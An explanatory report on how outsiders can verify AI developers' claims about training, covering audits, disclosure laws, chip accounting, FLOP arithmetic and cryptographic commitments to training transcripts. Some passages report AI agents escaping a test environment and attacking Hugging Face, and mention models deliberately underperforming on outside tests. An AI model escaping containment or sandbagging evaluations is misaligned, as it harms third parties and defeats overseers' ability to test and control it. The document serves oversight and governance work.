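# Verifying what AI developers say about training: audits, data exchange and on-site inspection

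## What does it mean to verify a claim about AI training?

Verifying a claim about AI training means that outsiders check what a company says about how it made its models. The most important companies to check are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies publish figures and promises about their data, computing power, safety tests and responses to problems. Outsiders mostly take these statements on trust because the evidence is stored on the developers' own machines.

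Customers, insurers and legislators want to know whether such claims are true. Governments have a harder version of the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same. States may therefore never reach an agreement that nobody can check, even if all of them would gain from it.

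### What a training run leaves behind

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. First, staff collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and split the rest into small units called tokens. This work leaves behind dataset inventories, licences, filtering code and token counts.

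The developer then feeds the data to thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The chips run the model on a batch of data, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat with the next batch, for weeks or months. The records from this stage are the training code and its settings, a curve of the model's error over time, and logs of which chips worked on which job and when. The usual measure of the work is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP.

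The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, mainly so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. A verifier can also compare a series of checkpoints with the model's declared history. Reinforcement learning usually follows the first long stage of training. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and further training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This stage leaves behind tasks, scoring rules, the model's attempts and more checkpoints. It also creates much of its training data as it goes, so a list of datasets made before the run cannot include that data.

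A training transcript is the data, code, settings and checkpoints from a training run, kept together so that someone else could replay the run. It is a strong record, but the developer writes and stores it, along with nearly everything else on this list. The electricity supplier's meter readings are among the few traces that someone else holds.

### Four kinds of claim

What developers state or promise about training falls into four kinds, and each rests on different records.

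| Subject of the claim | Example | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | "We trained on no patient records" | Dataset inventories, filtering code, training transcript |
| Computation used | "The run took 10^25 FLOP" | Chip logs, power readings, model size and token counts |
| Tests run and their results | "Before release the model scored below our danger limit" | Test questions and logs, the checkpoint under test |
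| Conduct during training | "We stopped the run after an incident" | Job schedules, incident reports, staff messages |

The rules that Baker and colleagues imagine for a future treaty cover similar topics: disclosure of training computation, limits on training data, regular tests, and halts when a model poses unmanageable risks. Baker and colleagues try to restate each rule as one about models, data and code, which a verifier can examine. For example, a halt becomes a rule that no new, more capable version of the risky model may appear. This works well enough for a halt, but less well for a claim such as "we told our board within a day", because the evidence for that is in emails and people's memories.

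Testing a finished model cannot replace checking the developer's records, because the model is a file of weights with no log of how it was trained. If it recites a passage from a book, that suggests the book was in its training data, but a model that recites nothing may also have trained on the book. Testing also cannot show how many failed runs came before the model, or whether the developer paused training in March. Even a claim about test results can be only partly checked by retesting. An outsider can measure what the model does now and still not know whether the developer ran its own test before release, on which checkpoint, and how many times.

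Baker and colleagues add that testing public products misses models that a company or state uses only internally, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester from the prompts or network address and fake the answers. They also point out that the same bad behaviour can have different histories. A model that helps with an attack may have had weak safeguards from the start, or someone may have trained good ones away. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect outside testing to become less informative over time, partly because more capable systems may deliberately perform below their ability.

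### The vocabulary of checking

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give a figure for training computation as one example. They distinguish this from evaluation, which measures what a system or company is like. Verification could confirm that a developer ran a given test and got a score of 12%, while devising and running a better test would be evaluation.

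Arms control uses "verification" a little differently. *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), by a United Nations panel of government experts, describes it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. The difference matters because a true statement can reveal a broken rule. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a developer honestly declares training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. A verifier may also establish that a training run stayed under a FLOP limit without knowing whether the limit made anyone safer.

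A *declaration* is a developer's formal statement of facts about its training, made so that someone can check it. Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare which large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. Declarations of use would include weights, training data, code, intermediate results and figures on how hard the chips worked, all under technical protection because they are the company's most valuable secrets. *Data exchange* is the regular sharing of agreed records with a verifier or between the parties. These records can be compared with other sources, so a false figure has to agree with records that its author does not control to go undetected. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, compares a state's reports with the information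 its own inspectors collect and with outside sources such as news and trade data.

In an *on-site inspection*, outsiders visit a data centre or office to compare what is there with what the developer declared. Wasil and colleagues distinguish visits to data centres, where inspectors can assess the size of the installation, from visits to developers, where they interview staff, read documents and examine training transcripts. Some arms agreements also allow challenge inspections, which take place at short notice and at undeclared sites. For these to work, inspectors have to know where to go, arrive before the evidence disappears and get sufficient access, and the UN panel expects limitations on all three.

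An *audit* is an independent examination of an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria. The frontier AI audits that Brundage and colleagues propose depend on deep access to non-public information. They cover the organisation as well as its models, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions. An audit can include an inspection and usually lasts longer than one.

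### The routes open to a verifier

In June 2025 a panel of independent scientists who advise the UN Secretary-General published a short assessment of what is technically possible. It represents their views and not the UN's position. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* starts with bad news: the techniques for understanding the inner workings of a model, known as interpretability, are not yet good enough to prove anything reliably to another party. The verifier has to work from the circumstances of development instead, and for this the Board lists four routes:

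- human-led audits, which need some access and some trust;
- software that keeps audit trails, possibly with cryptography to make them hard to falsify;
- hardware that attests to what a developer's machines did;
- protections for whistleblowers, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict their employer.

The Board thinks computing power is the most promising thing to check, mostly for physical reasons. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large data centres are hard to overlook and chips can be counted and withheld, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Under a reporting system the Board sketches, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out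 the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. The Board warns that developers could avoid some hardware checks by renting capacity in another country. The reporting system has another weakness, since a developer with its own data centres has no rental company to confirm its notice.

The Board also says that a verifier could confirm the provenance of training data today or in the near future. That is probably true of data the developer has declared, but much more doubtful for data it has not disclosed.

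### Correct and complete

A declaration can fail by including something false, which makes it incorrect, or by leaving out something that belongs in it, which makes it incomplete.

In a hypothetical declaration, a developer reports one training run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips, attaches a list of training datasets, and states that it paused training for two weeks after an incident. The list omits one dataset that the developer used, and the verifier does not know this.

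The amount of computation and the number of chips are questions of correctness. The verifier looks for evidence that fits or conflicts with the stated figure, and can do some of this with arithmetic alone. The dataset list is also a claim about completeness. Every item on it is real, so the verifier could check them all and find nothing wrong, but this would not show whether anything was left out. The words "one" and "paused" in the declaration are claims about completeness too. "One" run means that there was no second run, and "paused" means that for two weeks nobody continued the training, on these 20,000 chips or on any others.

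Completeness is harder to verify than correctness because the verifier cannot use the declaration to find what it omits. Inspectors can check each item on a list, but a search for missing items has no natural end, and finding nothing may only mean that they looked in the wrong place. In nuclear inspection, for example, the IAEA concentrated for decades on material at sites that states had declared. Then it discovered undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations, in states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. According to its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to strengthen its ability to verify completeness as well as correctness, which led to a new model agreement in 1997. Its inspectors now look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

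Baker and colleagues carry this structure over to AI. On the side of correctness, the verifier has to establish that declared training happened as described, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. On the side of completeness, it has to rule out undeclared use of known data centres, and hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. If all of this holds, no large violation can have taken place. The weakness of such a scheme is that a rational cheat picks the easiest gap. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of false reports about declared runs but only 20% of hidden data centres. The chance of catching a determined cheat is then about 20%, and better checks on declared runs would do nothing to raise it. (Baker and colleagues note that this ignores the practical costs of each way of cheating, and the possibility of several small violations adding up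 to a large one.)

They avoid the endless search by accounting for chips. If the verifier knows of every large cluster, and the declared work explains what every cluster did, then no cluster could have done a second large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes a similar approach. Two of its three goals are to locate computing power and to confirm that known computing power is not being used for a large training run, which is also what a verifier would need to know about a pause. The third is to confirm that test results are authentic.

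Chip accounting is much less useful for detecting the missing dataset. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. They observe that a rule covering 90% of a model's training data falls within that scope, but a rule covering all of it may not, because a developer could break it with only a little computation. If the missing dataset made up a third of the training data, the declared work would probably fall noticeably short of what the chips did, but if it made up a thousandth, the difference could be smaller than the measurement error. A small dataset can still matter a great deal if it covers a subject such as the handling of dangerous viruses.

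### Who is checking

How much evidence is enough depends on who asks for it and how much deceit they have to allow for.

A paid auditor works under contract with the developer. This has advantages, since companies already show secrets to financial auditors and security testers on such terms, and a specialist firm may understand the technology better than a ministry does. But the developer also pays for the audit, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers today can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. As of January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

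Unlike an auditor, a regulator can have the legal power to demand records and punish false answers. But its authority normally stops at the national border, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility for the work.

A rival state has the least reason to trust a developer's claims, so it needs what Brundage and colleagues call treaty-grade verification, which holds up even if the other side takes every opportunity to deceive. The developer's government has to assume that foreign inspectors want to steal the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues think competing governments are unlikely to grant each other deep access and suggest independent auditors as go-betweens, though they acknowledge that rival states have inspected each other's missile facilities. Hardware that reports on its own use might reduce the need for access. The UN's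 scientific advisers found no consensus on whether such hardware could work between states. Expert views ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

An auditor who notices the missing dataset may reasonably start by assuming that somebody forgot a line in a spreadsheet, and ask the developer about it. A regulator can also ask, and can back the question with the threat of a penalty. A rival state has to consider that the developer may have deliberately removed both the line and the files, and told its staff what to answer.

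## What must developers disclose, and do they?

A regulator can press a developer about a missing dataset only where the law requires the developer to answer. The European Union has had such a law since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce it a year later. In the United States, individual states impose these duties. Congress has a bill that one of its authors is rewriting, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

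| Instrument | Status | Who discloses what, and to whom | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to general-purpose models since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | All providers: training summary to the public, technical documents to the AI Office on request. Riskiest models: serious incidents to the AI Office | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| California AB 2013 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of generative AI: summary of training datasets, to the public | No designated body |
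| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers: safety framework and model reports to the public, incidents to the state | The attorney general, who can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers: safety framework to the public, incidents to the state | A new state office and the attorney general |
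| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature passed it in May 2026 | Developers of the largest models: information about safety | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills from 2025; not law at the end of that year | No new facts about training | Licensed private certifiers; auditors on a state register |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Frontier developers: model reports to the public, incidents to the federal government | Auditors and licensed verification organisations |
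| White House Accord | Voluntary; six companies signed in September 2026 | Internal and external auditors' reports, to the company's own board committee | An external auditor, with no common method |

### The European rules

Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market is that model's provider. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. Article 53(1)(d) requires the summary, which must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

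The AI Office can demand documents that go further than the summary. Under an annex to the Act, these documents cover the provenance of the training data, the computation in FLOP and the training time, so the regulator can obtain a compute figure that the public never sees. Providers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these duties include adversarial testing, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a longer deadline.

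The Commission can escalate by sending a binding request for information under Article 91. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Leaving out a dataset can therefore also lead to a fine. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. Article 93 lets it demand corrections and, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million.

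The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. In October the Commission was still reading replies from more than 30 companies. Arab48 says these replies concerned safety and security, which does not quite match Mondaq's account. The requests did not imply that any recipient had broken the law.

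The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models without relying on their providers' word, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These should help it check claims about what a model can do, but should be much less useful for checking training summaries.

Copyright holders, for whom the summaries are partly intended, have no direct way to complain about a bad summary. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers. A separate channel covers those duties but is for companies that build products on someone else's model. Insiders at the provider can use an anonymous inbox.

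### The American states

California deals with training data and catastrophic risk in separate laws. The training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. According to Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the summary covers the sources and number of data points, whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law applies to small developers as well as large ones, but it names no agency to check the summaries and sets no penalty of its own.

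SB 53 applies mainly to companies that train with more than 10^26 FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year. Each has to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and a report on every new frontier model it releases. It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send the office summaries of the risks it sees in its internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

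Each developer writes its own framework, so a cautious developer can promise very little. But SB 53 also prohibits false statements about whether the developer is following its framework, which gives outsiders something definite to check. The law does not require a developer to publish how much computation a training run took or to give an auditor access.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois goes further by providing for annual independent audits in SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (June 2026). The audits begin in 2028, so there is no record yet of how they work.

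Two California bills would have regulated AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, giving certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would also have taken complaints about them. Neither bill became law in 2025.

Federal officials have tried several times to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute.

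### Congress and the White House

The FRONTIER Act would move many of these duties into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees that day. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and requires more of the larger ones.

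According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the day of release, and report critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site, describes annual independent audits of large developers and continuing assessment of very large ones by licensed "independent verification organizations".

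The main dispute is over what would happen to state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, and that the new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers in November, which may help Trahan's version, but any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January.

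The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is already in operation, and is much looser. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: a company runs controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The two-page text creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so two companies could both honour it with audits that can't be compared. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI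 has cited the Accord as one reason for admitting four outside assessors.

These instruments cover the four kinds of claim unevenly. AB 2013 and the EU summary cover data, while the state frontier laws mostly cover tests and conduct. Outsiders are best placed to measure computation, but only the EU requires developers to report it, and only to the regulator.

### What developers have published

The EU summary is the best test of compliance, since every provider must fill in the same form. The results were poor in the first year. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) compared what OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral had published alongside their new models. Each offered a few sentences or a short list. OpenAI said that GPT-5 had trained on public internet data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. All three had signed the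 EU's voluntary code of practice, which repeats the duty to publish a summary.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz assessed the summaries more systematically in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), prepared for that year's ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They scored five summaries using a framework based on quality standards from software development. Four passed, including those of Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, which both release open models. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. By March 2026 they had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

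Disclosure changed once the Commission could impose fines. The same researchers now keep a public tracker, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which listed 80 summaries by autumn 2026. They had graded 64 of them from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's eight got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The small French company Pleias got A+ for both. The researchers also listed 46 models, 14 of them from Google, that they believed needed a summary but for which they could find none.

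Voluntary promises have a mixed record too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments that companies made in 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A company that scored zero had disclosed nothing that earned a mark, but it may still have guarded its weights well and may have had good reason not to publish the details.

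The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition revised the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

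The answers about training are worse than the average suggests. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI one point on the first 29 questions, which cover data and computation. OpenAI earned it by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It would have earned another by disclosing its training compute to one significant digit, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but it gave no figure. The scorers did not accept its mention of "rigorous filtering" of its data as a description of its methods.

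All these studies score what companies publish without establishing whether it is true. A developer that invented a plausible FLOP figure would earn the same point on the Stanford index as one that reported its real figure. A developer that left an embarrassing dataset out of an otherwise detailed EU summary might get a better grade than one that was vague about everything. The scores are still useful because they show which claims have been published, and unpublished claims are hard to check.

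### A state asks for the records

A lawsuit in California concerns whether a developer's public statements about its testing were true. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. No court has tested these allegations.

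The case relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A state can therefore challenge a misleading statement about training without a special AI statute. Getting the evidence is harder. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to the complaint, the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

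OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The spokesperson also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found. Both sides could be right about disclosure, because a company can publish a long report on an incident and still withhold the logs that would let someone else give a different account.

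Checking that a developer has reported every incident is as hard as checking that it has listed every dataset. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

### Three gaps in disclosure laws

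Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure laws with nutrition labels, and argue that the laws' supporters commit three fallacies, each involving a gap. The *specification gap* is between a law's purpose and the facts it makes companies disclose. The *enforcement gap* is between the legal duty to disclose and any mechanism for making companies disclose accurately. The *outcome gap* is between disclosure and real change in developers' behavior or public understanding. The European experience is relevant to all three gaps, but not equally.

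The purpose relevant to the specification gap is to help people, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of data from access to it. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs what they call membership access, where she names the book and gets a yes or no. The EU template provides only a description. It accepts broad ranges for dataset size and asks for the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume, so a book copied from a small website may not appear in the summary. Open Future, which campaigned for a stricter template, concedes that the EU template, even when properly completed, may not tell individuals whether their data was used.

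The gap is real, but the template does not explain all of it. Pleias and OpenAI filled in the same form, and Pleias got an A+ for usefulness while OpenAI got a D+. Open-source developers have less to hide, but their grades show that the form allows much better answers than the largest companies have given.

The evidence is clearest for the enforcement gap. The Commission gained the power to punish developers in August 2026, while the duty to publish a summary stayed the same. The leading developers published nothing adequate in the first seven months, but most had summaries on the tracker within a few months of the change. The threat of fines may not be the only cause, because other pressures were growing at the same time, including the Commission's informal talks with companies and the summer's security incidents.

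Disclosures may still be inaccurate. Shen and colleagues call their correctness *precision* and their completeness *recall*. Precision is easier to test, because a model usually assigns higher probability to text it trained on than to similar text it didn't. Recall is harder to test, because even the AI Office, which can demand documents and fine a company for leaving something out, needs some reason to suspect an omission.

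It is too early to say much about the outcome gap in Europe, because the Commission has had its powers for only four months. Open Future expects full summaries to show that the major developers all train on nearly the same public web data. If they do, publishing them might shift the political argument from blocking web crawlers towards paying for the material, without changing how any company trains its models.

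### Trade secrets and unclear rules

In December 2025 xAI sued to stop AB 2013, arguing that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets, force it to speak, and leave unclear how much detail was required. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. Legislators have accepted part of the trade-secret argument, since SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill both let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

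Open Future replies that a completed EU summary would reveal no meaningful secret, because everyone scrapes the same web. That is plausible for a list of large domains, but less convincing for the proportions in which a developer mixes its sources or the names of the specialist firms that write its training tasks, which competitors would want to know. Still, the secrecy objection is much weaker against showing records in confidence to a regulator or auditor than against publishing them. A developer that also refuses confidential access needs a different argument, such as that the regulator might leak the records.

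The complaint about unclear rules comes mostly from the industry's trade groups. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned in December 2026 that states could define AI products differently and burden small firms most. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. But most of these don't concern frontier training, and the California and New York frontier laws are similar enough that one set of documents could probably satisfy much of both.

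The critics have also found the rules unclear. Wang and colleagues think that the 2023 White House commitments were underspecified, which makes it hard to say when a company has kept one. The AIAL researchers report that their biggest difficulty was finding the EU summaries, because there is no consistent format or practice for publishing them. Some of the 46 missing summaries may have been published where nobody has found them.

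## What can be checked from records alone?

Developers themselves calculate the training computation they report to regulators. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP relies on such self-reporting because no technical method for verifying training exists yet. A verifier with access only to files and paperwork can test the reported figure in two ways. It can compare the figure with the developer's other figures and with outside records such as electricity bills, or it can take the slower route of obtaining the training transcript and recomputing parts of the run.

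### Arithmetic on a declaration

The computation in a training run follows roughly from the size of the model and the amount of data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

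In the hypothetical declaration from the first section, the developer reported using 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips. Suppose it also declares 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13). Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 2.4 × 10^25, which matches the declared FLOP.

The verifier can then work out how long the run should have taken. Suppose each chip has a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second but performs only 4 × 10^14 useful ones, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The run then needs 6 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 16.7 million chip-hours. On 20,000 chips that is 833 hours, or 35 days. If the developer had declared a run of 12 days, the chips would have had to exceed their maximum speed, so at least one of the figures would be wrong.

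The same check works on a real model, Llama 3.1. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Meta's figures of 405 billion parameters and about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The formula implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. At the speed assumed above, the run would have taken 67 days. If Meta reported a token count or training time far from these values, it would need to explain the difference.

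Outside records provide a further test because the developer does not write them. Invoices from the chip supplier set an upper limit on how many chips the developer could have used. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the example run needs 28 megawatts for 35 days, or about 23 gigawatt-hours. An electricity bill for 5 gigawatt-hours would contradict the declaration, while a bill for 23 would fit either the declared run or 35 days of answering customers' questions on the same chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption alone if a well-resourced state is trying to hide the difference.

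Satellite images are weaker evidence. They can show whether a building, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation are plausibly large enough for 20,000 chips. Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to more robust methods.

The useful speed of the chips is the least certain number in this calculation. If the developer claimed 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second instead of 4 × 10^14, the declared run would appear to take 70 days. The developer could finish it in 35 and use the other 35 for an undeclared run of the same size. A verifier would need to know how fast those chips could have done the work, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems. The arithmetic is therefore likely to catch a figure that is wrong by a factor of three but likely to miss one that is wrong by a fifth. This is often precise enough for a legal threshold. To move the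 example run below 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to understate its compute by more than half and then falsify the parameter or token count to match.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula works for a model that uses all its parameters on every token of a fixed dataset. Many recent models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, an example from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, has roughly a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token. A verifier who put the total into the formula would overestimate the computation about thirtyfold.

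Reinforcement learning causes a different error. Generating the model's attempts at its tasks takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer may train on only some of the attempts. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains on a quarter of them. Generating the attempts takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training takes 3 × 10^24. A verifier who applied the formula to the 2.5 trillion training tokens would miss more than half of the computation. Chips also tend to run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so chip-hours are a poor guide to FLOP in reinforcement learning.

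In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 2.4 × 10^25. The lower figure is correct for the student, but it is incomplete if the rule also counts the teacher's training. A verifier can add the teacher's compute only if it knows there was a teacher.

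Power bills and satellite images become less useful when a developer spreads one training run over several data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. Four such sites could complete the example run in about 35 days if the connections between them were fast enough, and no single site would use enough electricity to suggest a run of that size.

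### Committing to a transcript

Replaying parts of the run avoids most of these problems, because the verifier looks at the training steps themselves. But this works only if the developer can't rewrite the transcript after learning which parts the verifier wants to see.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A checkpoint of the example model takes up about 400 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter, but the developer can hand over just its hash, which doesn't reveal the weights. If the verifier later receives the checkpoint, it can compute the hash again and see whether anyone has altered the file.

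A long run produces many files. The developer can hash each of them, then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat this until only one hash is left. This is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash commits the developer to the entire transcript. To show later that a particular file was in a transcript of a million files, the developer needs only about 20 other hashes.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, describe a full procedure for a company that pays an outside provider to train a model on its behalf. Applied to a developer and a verifier, it works like this:

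1. Before training, the developer fixes the starting weights, the dataset and its order, the training settings and the seeds for any random choices.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals, with whatever else the software needs to resume from them.
3. After training, it commits to the final model and the whole series of checkpoints by publishing their hashes.
4. A public source of randomness then selects some segments, which are the stretches of training between neighbouring checkpoints.
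5. The developer hands over the two checkpoints at the ends of each selected segment, and the verifier compares them with the hashes.
6. The verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the declared training steps on its own chips, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The checkpoint that ends one segment also begins the next, so the developer cannot prepare a separate, convenient pair of checkpoints for every segment. The series must also start from the declared initial weights and end at the model the developer delivered.

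In the example run, saving a checkpoint every hour would produce 833 segments of 20,000 chip-hours each and about 330 terabytes of stored weights. A verifier with 1,000 similar chips would need almost a week to replay eight segments, about 1% of the run. The number of segments it should sample depends on how small a violation it needs to catch.

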